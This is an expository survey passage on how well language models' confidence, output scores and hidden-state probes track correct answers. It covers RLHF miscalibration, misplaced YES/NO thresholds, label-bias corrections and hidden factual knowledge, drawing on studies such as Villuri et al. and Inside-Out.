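Companies usually train a base model further before releasing it as an assistant, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to give replies people prefer. In a brief experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that RLHF versions of their models looked badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions. They largely fixed this by dividing every logit by a single temperature of 2.5 before applying softmax.

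With two options, a logit margin of 5 gives the favoured one a probability of 99.3%. Dividing by a temperature of 2.5 reduces the margin to 2 and the probability to 88%. The favoured option stays the same, so accuracy does not change. A single temperature, used for three different tests, could not have added information about which answers were wrong. RLHF had mostly preserved that information while making the probabilities too extreme, although the researchers warned that heavier training might do damage that no temperature could repair.

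OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) charts the same effect. On a subset of MMLU, GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, and matched it much less well afterwards. Average accuracy on a separate set of exams barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%. The chart doesn't show whether post-training destroyed information or only changed the scale of the confidence values, because the calibration curve would look much the same in both cases.

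*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives a theoretical reason to expect base models to be better calibrated. If a model is 70% confident on some group of questions but right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by making its top answers to those questions a little less likely. Ordinary training rewards this improvement, so it should produce the correction if it is easy to learn. To make it, the model would need some internal estimate of how likely it is to give, say, a "Paris" answer before it has chosen the words. The paper proves that calibration is equivalent to having no such corrections left to make, but it gives only partial proofs for the rest of the argument.

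Its experiments, on four datasets and models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights, fit the theory. They measured confidence by how often sampled answers shared a meaning. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they wrote out their reasoning first, perhaps because they could not predict their final answer at the outset. Assistant versions were not reliably calibrated either. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses an assistant's better-calibrated base model to recalibrate the assistant without changing its weights.

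### Token probabilities in newer models

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) reports less favourable results from a test of factual knowledge. The study covered 21 causal language models, which predict each token from the ones before it. They ranged from GPT-2 to the recent Qwen3.5 family, and the largest had 12 billion weights. For each of 7,731 facts, the researchers wrote one statement per candidate answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They computed the probability of each full statement, rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1, and took the highest as the model's confidence.

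This confidence was generally too high. The average expected calibration error, computed with equal numbers of answers in each bin, was 0.213. Using the difference between the highest and second-highest probabilities as the confidence halved the error to 0.107. The best method averaged the confidence over five wordings of each fact, counting it as zero whenever a wording led to a different answer. For the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model, this method reduced the error from 0.114 to 0.034.

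Larger models again did better, but this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears. The calibration error of the raw confidence fell from 0.247 for the smallest Qwen3.5 model tested to 0.114 for the largest, while accuracy rose from 21.6% to 51.0%. An overconfident model's calibration error falls when it gets more answers right, even if its confidence stays the same. Kissling and colleagues share this concern.

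The results depend heavily on the test. On a second dataset, with four possible continuations of each Wikipedia passage, the ten older models had an average error of 0.475. Subtracting the second-highest probability lowered their error slightly but raised it for the newer Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 0.284 to 0.544 for the largest Qwen3.5 model. Since the subtraction can only lower a score, that model must have been underconfident on this dataset.

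These results do not contradict the 2022 findings, because the newer test never showed models the candidate answers side by side, which Kadavath and colleagues considered crucial. Both studies indicate that the same kind of model can look well or badly calibrated depending on how researchers question it. Kim and Kang's experiments, which kept the answers the same but changed the context, also support this.

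### The claim that P(True) supports

P(True) supports the second of the four claims about capability, that the information is usable. The weights stayed fixed, the prompt was the first one the researchers tried, and the model could not have learned from a handful of verdicts which of its many other answers were wrong. Usable information is also decodable. The evidence is strongest for large base models answering short questions.

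The experiments do not test whether the model uses the information when it answers. P(True) comes from a separate run after the answer is complete, so it cannot have influenced that answer. The model might have used a similar estimate while answering, but P(True) cannot show whether it did. P(True) also falls well short of a reliable capability, because its calibration depended on worked examples and, in ordinary use, nobody asks the model whether its answer is true.

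## A model that answers yes to everything but ranks the cases correctly

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a more extreme form of the lean towards "true" that Kadavath and colleagues saw in arithmetic. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 600 million weights, 1,200 questions asking whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. The conclusion followed in exactly half of them, but the model answered YES every time. Its accuracy was therefore 50%, and its answers gave no information about which conclusions were valid.

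The scores behind the answers were much more informative. The margin between the model's logits for YES and NO ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, and a linear probe on the hidden states reached 0.964. Most of the information about validity was therefore still present in the model's output scores and was lost only when the software turned those scores into a word.

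### The logic task and its foils

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, wrote out the same proofs in many subject areas to separate logical form from topic. Villuri and colleagues turned this collection into a test. It has 30 proof structures of 8 to 16 steps, each in 20 subject areas, for a total of 600 sets of premises. The prompt listed the premises, gave a candidate conclusion and asked for one word, YES or NO. Each set of premises appeared twice, once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, a false conclusion that differs from the true one by a single change of meaning.

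A language model wrote the 600 foils under strict rules. In 527 of them, the polarity of the conclusion is reversed, for example by adding a "not". Another 46 replace one of the things mentioned with another from the premises, and the remaining 27 exchange parts of the conclusion. For example, if the true conclusion is that an application builds successfully and a module has passed its tests, the foil is that the module builds successfully and the application has passed its tests. In case the language model's foils shared a pattern that gave them away, the researchers also generated 503 more with fixed rules, such as turning "some" into "all". Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all of these too, and it still answered YES every time when the prompt listed the two options in the other order.

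The researchers trained the probe on 29 proof structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each structure had served as the test. With a random split, the same proof could have appeared in training as a story about software and in testing as a story about gardening, and the probe might have done well by recognising the usual form of its conclusion. The researchers also chose the layer using only the training structures, and they chose layer 18 all 30 times. The probe scored at least 0.90 on every held-out structure. On 73 foils with essentially the same words as the true conclusion in a different order, it scored 0.897, so it was not just detecting suspicious words.

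In this test, the model judges statements that someone else wrote. This is relevant to self-knowledge because P(True) works the same way, except that the model judges its own answer instead of a candidate conclusion.

### How a good ranking becomes a useless answer

The margin is a fixed linear reading of the model's final hidden state $h$:

$$m = z_{YES} - z_{NO} = u \cdot h$$

Here $u$ is the difference between the two lists of weights that the model uses to score YES and NO. If only these two words are allowed, the software picks YES whenever $m$ is above zero. An invented example with six trials shows what can go wrong.

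| Conclusion | Margin | Probability of YES | Default answer | Answer with a cut-off at 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.5 | 97% | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.2 | 96% | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 3.0 | 95% | YES | YES |
| Valid | 2.8 | 94% | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 2.6 | 93% | YES | NO |
| Invalid | 2.3 | 91% | YES | NO |

Every margin is above zero, so the default answer is always YES and three of the six answers are right. But if each valid conclusion is paired with each invalid one, the valid one has the larger margin in eight of the nine pairs. The exception is the pair with a valid conclusion at 2.8 and an invalid one at 3.0. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 0.889, nearly the same as for the real model. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 2.7 makes five of the six answers right.

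Villuri and colleagues measure how badly the cut-off is placed by dividing the average margin by the standard deviation of the margins. In the invented example, the average is 2.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.39, so the offset is 7.4 standard deviations. For Qwen3-0.6B on the logic task, the offset was 4.6. The model's margins varied with validity, but only within a narrow band so far above zero that ordinary variation could not produce a NO.

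### Threshold, readout or absence

A misplaced threshold is not the only thing that can make an answer uninformative. The probe and the margin together help distinguish the possible causes. Both are linear readings, but the probe can use any layer and direction, while the margin can use only the direction $u$ that the model was trained with.

| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Prediction |
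|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | One number repairs the answers, and so does a prompt that moves the threshold |
| Misaligned readout | Near 0.5 | High | Neither of these works, and a repair needs access to the hidden states |
| Absence | Low | About as low | Nothing works, because a linear probe finds no further verdict to recover |

The prediction for absence, that nothing works, is too strong. A model that has not worked out an answer by the end of the prompt may still do so by writing out its reasoning, if the prompt allows it. The prediction can hold only for methods that try to recover a verdict the model has already reached.

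Qwen3-0.6B's main problem is a misplaced threshold, though its readout is also slightly misaligned. The probe scored 0.076 higher than the margin (95% interval 0.057 to 0.096). The researchers also measured how far apart the valid and invalid cases lie along each direction, in units of their spread. The separation was 1.72 along the model's own direction $u$, or 75% of the 2.28 along the best probe direction. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the separation was 3.74 along both directions.

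### Moving the threshold

If the threshold is the main fault, changing it should recover most of the lost accuracy. Villuri and colleagues chose one threshold using the margins from 29 proof structures, applied it to the thirtieth, and repeated this for all 30. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. The best threshold was about 2.93 and hardly changed between rounds. If the margins of valid and invalid cases form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.887 allows an accuracy of about 80% at best, so changing the threshold achieved practically all the accuracy that the ranking allowed.

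The researchers set the cut-off using about 1,160 labelled examples in each round. A single number cannot store the answers, but it did supply the boundary between YES and NO that the model lacked. They got the same 81.0% without individual labels by putting the cut-off at the median margin, but this worked only because they knew that half of the conclusions were valid. If 90% had been valid, a cut-off at the median would still have labelled half of all the conclusions invalid. Accuracy could not have exceeded 60%, while a model that always answered YES would have scored 90%.

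Worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted cut-off. With four examples taken from two structures, the model scored 81.4% on the other 28 structures. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, while the AUROC of the margin barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples seem to have worked mainly by shifting all the margins down until they straddled zero. But they also changed the order of the trials, since the rank correlation between the margins before and after was 0.79, and a shift alone would have left it at 1.

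Letting the model reason in writing for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%. No cut-off on the original margins could have reached that accuracy, so the written steps must have added computation. The probe's accuracy was similar, at 89.8%, but the reasoning may not have used the same information. The researchers do not settle how the reasoning raised accuracy.

### Larger models and other wordings

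The misplaced threshold was gone in the larger models of the same family.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8-billion-weight model did worse than the 4-billion one in free replies because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. On the rest it was right 93.7% of the time. Forcing it to choose between the two words raised its overall accuracy from 84.8% to 94.3% with the cut-off left at zero. The calibrated margins that Villuri and colleagues credit for the gain did not improve on this, giving 94.2%. The evidence that moving the cut-off repairs a model's answers comes from the smallest model.

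In the larger models, the probe's lead over the margin shrank to about 0.01, barely distinguishable from zero. The probe still had some practical value, because on the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, a probe trained on other structures gave the right verdict 63.4% of the time.

In this family, the bias toward YES seems to arise in small models during their original training. The base version of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which had no training to make it an agreeable assistant, also answered YES almost every time, with an offset of 2.6 standard deviations. The 4-billion-parameter base model had an offset of only −0.2 and was right 91.4% of the time. It is unclear whether assistant training makes the bias worse.

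The researchers tested the effect of wording on five models from three families by varying the phrasing of the question, the words used for the two answers and the order of the options. In the 90 combinations where the answer words had a natural meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Beyond about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance however good the model was. This is partly arithmetic, since a model whose margins nearly all lie on one side of zero has to score about 50% on a balanced test. The ranking of the cases, however, stayed comparatively stable. For each model, the AUROC of the margin varied two to eight times less than accuracy did, so most of the variation in accuracy between prompts came from the threshold. With a fitted cut-off, the standard deviation of the 4-billion model's accuracy across prompts dropped from 0.107 to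 0.022.

The other 30 combinations used arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one. The larger models sometimes ranked these cases backwards. With one order of the options, the 4-billion model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, which means it ranked 97% of pairs wrongly. Such a score contains as much information as one that ranks 97% correctly, but no cut-off can use it, and accuracy after the repair stayed near 50%. None of the three diagnoses quite fits this case, because the model separated the conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong symbol to each group. One bit of outside information, that the symbols were reversed, would have been enough to fix this.

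### Label bias in earlier work

Researchers knew about misplaced thresholds well before they connected them with hidden knowledge. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied GPT-3 on tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where the prompt gives a few labelled examples and then a new case. Reordering four examples could move the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-weight version from 54.3% to 93.4%. The researchers traced this to a preference for labels frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and words common in the training data. These preferences usually just shifted the model's probabilities. For one prompt, GPT-3 called too many reviews positive at the default cut-off of 50%, but a cut-off of 68% would have made it 94% accurate.

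Their repair, contextual calibration, needs no labels. They replace the new case with "N/A", which should favour neither answer, and measure the probability the model gives each answer. In one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for "N/A". They then divide each answer's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A", so the review counts as positive only if "Positive" gets more than 61.8%. This raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The same experiments show that worked examples can be an unreliable repair. After three positive reviews followed by one negative, GPT-3 called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Four examples brought Qwen3-0.6B's threshold almost exactly to the centre, but a different four might have pushed it past the centre.

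Contextual calibration reached only 55.9% on the logic task. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) had already described a likely reason in *Batch Calibration*. When a task asks whether one text follows from another, putting "N/A" in both places is meant as an empty input, but it creates a pair of identical texts, so the model leans towards saying that one follows from the other. They instead average the model's scores over a batch of real, unlabelled cases and subtract that average. This avoids the empty input but, like the median, works best when the answers in the batch are roughly balanced.

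The bias can also favour NO. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested 12 open models with up to 70 billion weights and found a moderate lean towards "No" on yes-or-no questions, generally weaker in larger and instruction-tuned models. They corrected for it by averaging each option's log-probability over 100 questions with a known, balanced mix of answers and subtracting that average. This raised the score of the base Llama-3.1-8B on a set of reading questions from 59.0% to 87.9%. The correction changed little on four-option exam questions, because the models had no strong preference among the options.

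These corrections rarely carry over. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the original gain in accuracy and reduction in bias. Only about 10% of transfers to another prompt format or another model succeeded, and 22% of transfers to another dataset did. On the logic task, too, a threshold fitted to one phrasing gave between 63% and 83% accuracy on another. A misplaced threshold is easy to fix for a given model, task and wording, but someone has to refit it whenever one of these changes, and this is a large part of the difference between a latent capability and a reliable one.

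Villuri and colleagues corrected the threshold outside the model. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, instead tried to shift a threshold by altering the hidden states, known as steering, for the decision whether to use a tool. They borrow their terms from signal-detection theory, in which sensitivity is how well an observer tells two kinds of case apart and the criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before saying yes. Steering moved the criterion of all five models they examined most closely, though in two of them the shift was small and did not hold up under further checks. Where a benchmark had a fixed answer word, adding one constant to that word's logit worked as well as steering in 19 of 20 comparisons, so access to the hidden states gave almost no advantage for moving the threshold.

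### Logic or plausibility

The ranking may not reflect logic alone, because a foil made by negating a true conclusion can sound odd even to a reader who has not seen the premises. To measure this effect, Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on the candidate conclusions without the premises. It scored 0.817, while the comparable probe with premises scored 0.962. With premises from a different problem, the score was 0.828.

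How much the premises help depends on the type of foil. For negated conclusions, a probe without the premises reached 0.933. For foils that swap who did what to whom, it reached only 0.592, and adding the premises raised this to 0.915. Those swaps are the best evidence that the model does something like checking an inference, but there are only 46 of them, and nearly 88% of the foils in the balanced test are negated conclusions. The researchers ran this control only on the probe, not on the margin, so it is uncertain how much of the margin's 0.887, and of the repaired 81.0%, comes from logic and how much from how plausible the sentences sound on their own.

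A second task removes the problem by design. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and then two up, and the candidate gives its final position. Each false position is the true end point of another path with the same number of moves, so the coordinates alone don't show whether the candidate is correct. A probe given only the candidate scored 0.500.

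Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which suggests that the information was absent, at least in a form a linear probe can detect. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a wider gap than on the logic task. Here a good part of the little information the model had computed did not reach its output scores, so no cut-off could have recovered it. A model with 1.7 billion weights had the more familiar fault of ranking the cases well but using a poor cut-off. Its answers were 52.5% accurate, its margin scored 0.799, and a fitted cut-off raised accuracy to 70.9%.

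The maze results make it less likely that the method finds hidden verdicts everywhere. They also weaken the broader claim that log-probabilities recover nearly everything. That claim rests on English logic problems made from templates and on models with at most 8 billion weights. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) tests it on more natural material. Three models with 7 to 12 billion weights solved mathematics problems and then judged their own solutions. Both the probability of YES and a probe on the same judging step ranked the solutions, and the probe scored higher in five of six comparisons, by 0.030 to 0.169. The largest gap was for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the probability of YES scored 0.696 and the probe 0.865.

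Their probe was a small neural network trained on thousands of labelled solutions, so the labels may account for some of its advantage. When they trained it on one set of problems and used it on the other, it did worse in five of six cases than the probability of YES, which needs no training. The two sets also differed in numerical precision and permitted length, which may explain some of the drop. The gap between probe and output is larger in some models than the logic task suggests, but it is hard to exploit without new labels.

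### When the model writes the answer itself

An advantage of asking a model to check a given conclusion is that it replies with a single word. In most work on hidden knowledge, the model instead writes its own answer, and a probe predicts whether that answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues started with this design but switched to YES and NO replies because of what they found.

They asked models to write the conclusion themselves and compared hidden-state probes with a simple classifier that used ten surface features of the written answer, such as its length, its format and whether it looked complete. When they marked answers by keyword overlap, the surface features scored 0.870 on new structures and the probes scored 0.856. When two strong language models marked the answers, the surface features scored well above the probes for the 4-billion-parameter model, with 0.947 against 0.818 under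 strict marking and 0.970 against 0.837 under lenient marking. Adding the hidden states to the surface features did not improve the score. These models usually fail by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so a reader can often tell from the surface features that an answer is wrong.

Marking answers by keyword overlap created some of the apparent signal. Overlap depends partly on how long and complete an answer is, so anything that encodes length will predict the mark, even on new structures. Proper marking cut the share of answers counted as strictly correct from 15.7% to 5.5% and changed which predictors did well. Reading the hidden states before the model began to write did not help either, since four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, then beat every probe on new structures.

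When a model is right only about one time in twenty and visibly wrong the rest of the time, surface features can easily predict which answers are right. They should do worse when the wrong answers are well formed, but the problem is not confined to very weak models. Gulati and Wunder trained a classifier on seven surface features of solutions to grade-school problems, including the numbers of words and digits, and it still scored between 0.771 and 0.801 on the competition problems in MATH. The hidden states may well hold more information than the written answer, but a probe's score on freely written answers is evidence of this only if it beats the score of a classifier given only the written answer.

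## Correct answers that a model recognises but does not produce

The open model Gemma-2-9B most often answered "BMW" when asked which company makes the Volvo B58. BMW makes an engine called the B58, but the Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses. In 1,000 sampled answers, the model sometimes wrote "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses". But a linear probe on its hidden states ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

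This example comes from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which studies whether models hold more factual knowledge than they express. It compares several answers to the same question, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting that the question is hard.

### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge relative to a scoring method, which is any rule that uses the model to give each proposed answer a number. For a question $q$, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one. The model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

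$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, $a$ is a correct answer, $\tilde a$ is a wrong one, and $S$ is the scoring method. The full measure, $K$, averages this over different wordings of the question. It resembles AUROC, except that it compares only answers to the same question and counts a tie as a failure. A stricter version, $K^*$, is 1 if the correct answer scores higher in every pair and 0 otherwise.

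Suppose Anna Reiss wrote a certain novel. The candidate answers to "Who wrote this novel?" are as follows (all names and scores are invented).

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Holt | No | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Peter Lang | No | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Anna Reiss | Yes | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| James Cole | No | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A. Reiss | Yes | 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

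Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them puts only one pair in the right order (Anna Reiss above James Cole), so $K$ is 0.17. Ranking by P(True) puts five pairs in the right order, for a $K$ of 0.83, and ranking by the probe's score puts all six in the right order, for a $K$ of 1.

The first two methods are external, because they use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. The probe is internal, because it uses hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method $T$ beats every external method in the set $\mathcal{E}$ by a margin $\Delta$ large enough to rule out chance:

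$$\bar K(T) > \max_{S\in\mathcal{E}} \bar K(S) + \Delta$$

The bars denote averages over the facts. In the example, the probe's score of 1.00 is 20% higher than the best external score of 0.83. A misplaced threshold, which was Qwen3-0.6B's main fault on the logic task, cannot produce this gap because the scores depend only on how the answers are ranked.

### How large the gap is

Gekhman and colleagues tested assistant versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked whom a person married, who wrote a book, which company made a product, or which record label represents a musician. For each question, they collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. They added the dataset's own answer if the model had not sampled it, which happened for 64% of the questions. Another language model graded the answers.

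The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions about the same four relations. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a higher temperature. Without this selection, most of the wrong answers would have come from questions whose answers the model did not know. The probe might then have learned to separate familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, which would not help it rank answers to the same question.

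In all 12 combinations of model and relation, the probe scored higher than the three external methods: P(True), the probability of the answer, and that probability adjusted for length. The average relative gap over the best external method was 40%, about the difference between ordering 50% and 70% of the pairs correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best external method in every combination, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. Some knowledge that is missing from a model's answers therefore appears when the model is asked about a specific answer.

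The definition requires a comparison with every possible external method, but the study included only three. Only the probe was trained on labelled examples, so a trained combination of the external scores might have narrowed the gap. The study also used one wording per question, although the definition averages over wordings. Kim and Kang's results suggest that other prompts might have given the external methods better scores.

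### Answers that 1,000 samples miss

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the correct answer to the list, and in 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only the questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

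Here, "never produced" means very improbable, not impossible. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time. Drawing more samples would help only slowly, because the later ones were mostly repeats or very unlikely answers.

The probe's training makes it less likely that the probe ranked the added answer first because it looked unlike the model's own answers. The correct training examples were greedy answers, which tend to be probable, so a probe that had learned to rank probable answers higher would have ranked the added one low. A more direct check would be to add a wrong answer of the same kind that the model had also never sampled.

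These missing answers limit any method that samples many answers and picks the best. The table gives average accuracy across the three models.

| Way of choosing an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Most probable sample | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| The same, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
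| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

Choosing with the probe improved on greedy decoding by only 2.5 percentage points, or 12% in relative terms. Adding the correct answers that sampling failed to produce would have gained another 8.3 points. Better sampling would solve only part of the problem, however, because a larger loss, 20.6 points, came from questions where a correct answer was among the samples but the probe ranked another answer higher. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of those correct samples were guesses.

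### Where in an answer the information sits

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had already used a probe to choose among sampled answers. They first looked for the tokens where the probe worked best. Earlier work had mostly probed the last token of the answer or of the prompt. They identified what they call the exact answer tokens, which make the answer wrong if changed, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city".

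Reading the exact answer improved error detection, as these AUROC scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct show.

| Signal | Trivia | Gender bias (WinoBias) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token written | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

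These scores compare answers to different questions, so features of the written answer might explain some of the probe's success, as they did when Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions. The probes also transferred poorly when Orgad and colleagues trained one on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most results were above chance, but token scores alone did about as well in most cases. The probes did better mainly between tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. This counts against a single general signal of truth inside the model.

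Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers per question and used the probe to choose one. In some groups of questions, such as those where the model usually gave a wrong answer but sometimes the right one, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. The size of the gain partly reflects how they formed the groups. When a group is defined by the most frequent answer being wrong, choosing the most frequent answer always fails, and almost any other rule will look better. The researchers present the probe as a diagnostic tool, not as a way to prevent errors.

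They also trained probes to predict what kind of error a model makes. The probes were fairly good at identifying questions to which the model gave many different answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 across four models. For questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. The evidence in the hidden states is weakest in these cases, where a hidden correct belief would be most striking.

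### Disagreement without a hidden belief

A probe can be more accurate than a model's answers without any confident knowledge behind it. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, studied two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of factual questions with two possible answers. They compared the probabilities of the two answers with the verdicts of a linear probe, and distinguished three kinds of disagreement:

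- **Confabulation:** the model gives a wrong answer with high probability, while the probe is unsure.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe and the model's answers are each better on different questions.
- **"Deception":** the probe is confidently right and the model's answer is confidently wrong. The term comes from earlier work, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the models intended to deceive.

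The first two kinds accounted for most disagreements. The probes were better calibrated than the answers, and much of their advantage came from uncertain cases. If a model assigns 95% probability to a wrong answer and the probe assigns 52% to the right one, the probe counts as correct and the model as wrong, but this result doesn't suggest that the model firmly held the right answer internally.

The answers also contained information that the probes missed. A weighted average of the two did better than the probe alone in four of six comparisons. For GPT-J on science questions, the model's answers were 84.1% accurate, the probe 88.6% and the average 90.5%.

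Confident disagreement was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false statements, where GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time and the probe's 71.0%. GPT-J's near-chance accuracy might reflect a misplaced threshold. Liu and colleagues also expected better prompts to change the result, since they had used only one per experiment.

Their explanation only partly covers *Inside-Out*, because poor calibration across questions cannot change the order of answers to one question. However, the paper's ranking measure ignores how confident the probe is. For the Volvo B58, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465, "Volvo" 0.080 and the wrong answer "BMW Group" 0.065. Every correct answer scored above every wrong one, which the paper defines as perfect knowledge of the fact, even though no answer reached 0.5 and "Volvo" only just beat "BMW Group". *Inside-Out* therefore shows that the right answer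 can score highest, which is a weaker claim than that the model is confident in it.

### Feeding the probe's verdict back into the model

If hidden states favour the right answer, changing those states might bring the model's choice into line with it. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the same hidden state. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option that the model will choose. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the state that gives the prediction probe the same scores as the knowledge probe:

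$$h' = h + W\,(W^{\top}W)^{-1}(z_{know} - z_{pred})$$

Here $h$ is the original state, $h'$ the adjusted one, $W$ the weights of the prediction probe, and $z_{know}$ and $z_{pred}$ the two probes' scores for the options. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 56.7% of the time and the knowledge probe 76.3%. KAPPA raised the model's accuracy to 73.5%. It added 1.5 to 5 points on reasoning questions, but little on most of the knowledge tests, where the probe and the model were almost equally accurate. This is compatible with *Inside-Out*, because multiple-choice questions display the correct answer and the model does not have to produce it.

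The improvement shows that changes to the hidden state can control the model's choice. It is weaker evidence that the model already had the knowledge in a usable form. Unlike most steering, KAPPA adds a different vector for each question, computed from a probe trained on correct answers. If the probe has learned a shortcut, KAPPA passes it on. In BBQ, a test of social bias, "undetermined" is the correct option for about half of the questions, and Llama chose it much too rarely, so a probe could do better partly by learning to favour it.

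Probes trained on one dataset often failed on another, as in Orgad and colleagues' study. When Park and colleagues applied KAPPA to free-form answers from Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose only from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on school mathematics.

### Failures of recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap using behavior alone, which makes it possible to test models whose weights are private. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. They count it as known only if the model answers four questions correctly, two in the direction of the passage and two in reverse. For example, one fact is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, and a reverse question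 asks which band played its first gig there.

Strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%. Part of this gap comes from the different standards. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A model that passed each of the four independently 93% of the time would know only about 75% of the facts. Reverse questions give clearer evidence of a recall problem. Models did worse on them than on direct questions when they had to write the answer, but generally not when they could choose it from several options.

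Calderon and colleagues suggest that when knowledge seems hidden, the model may be able to recall it only in the right context. This explanation also fits the older models, though nobody has shown that they would produce the answers missing from the 1,000 samples after a suitable passage.

A much smaller hint, the first token of the correct answer, can also help. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 open models this token and let them continue. Among questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. But the hint may let a model guess an answer it does not know. For example, a model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris.

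To control for this, the researchers also gave models a wrong first token that fit the same type of answer and was about as probable. In the four models tested this way, the model continued the correct start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of questions, where chance is 50%. This suggests some real recognition, but not a strong signal. When the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B try 36 possible first characters and keep the answer it scored highest, accuracy improved little. Two thirds of the questions had a correct answer among the candidates, but the model usually gave a higher score to the answer that began with its own wrong start. A control like the matched wrong token would help with the answers added in *Inside-Out*.

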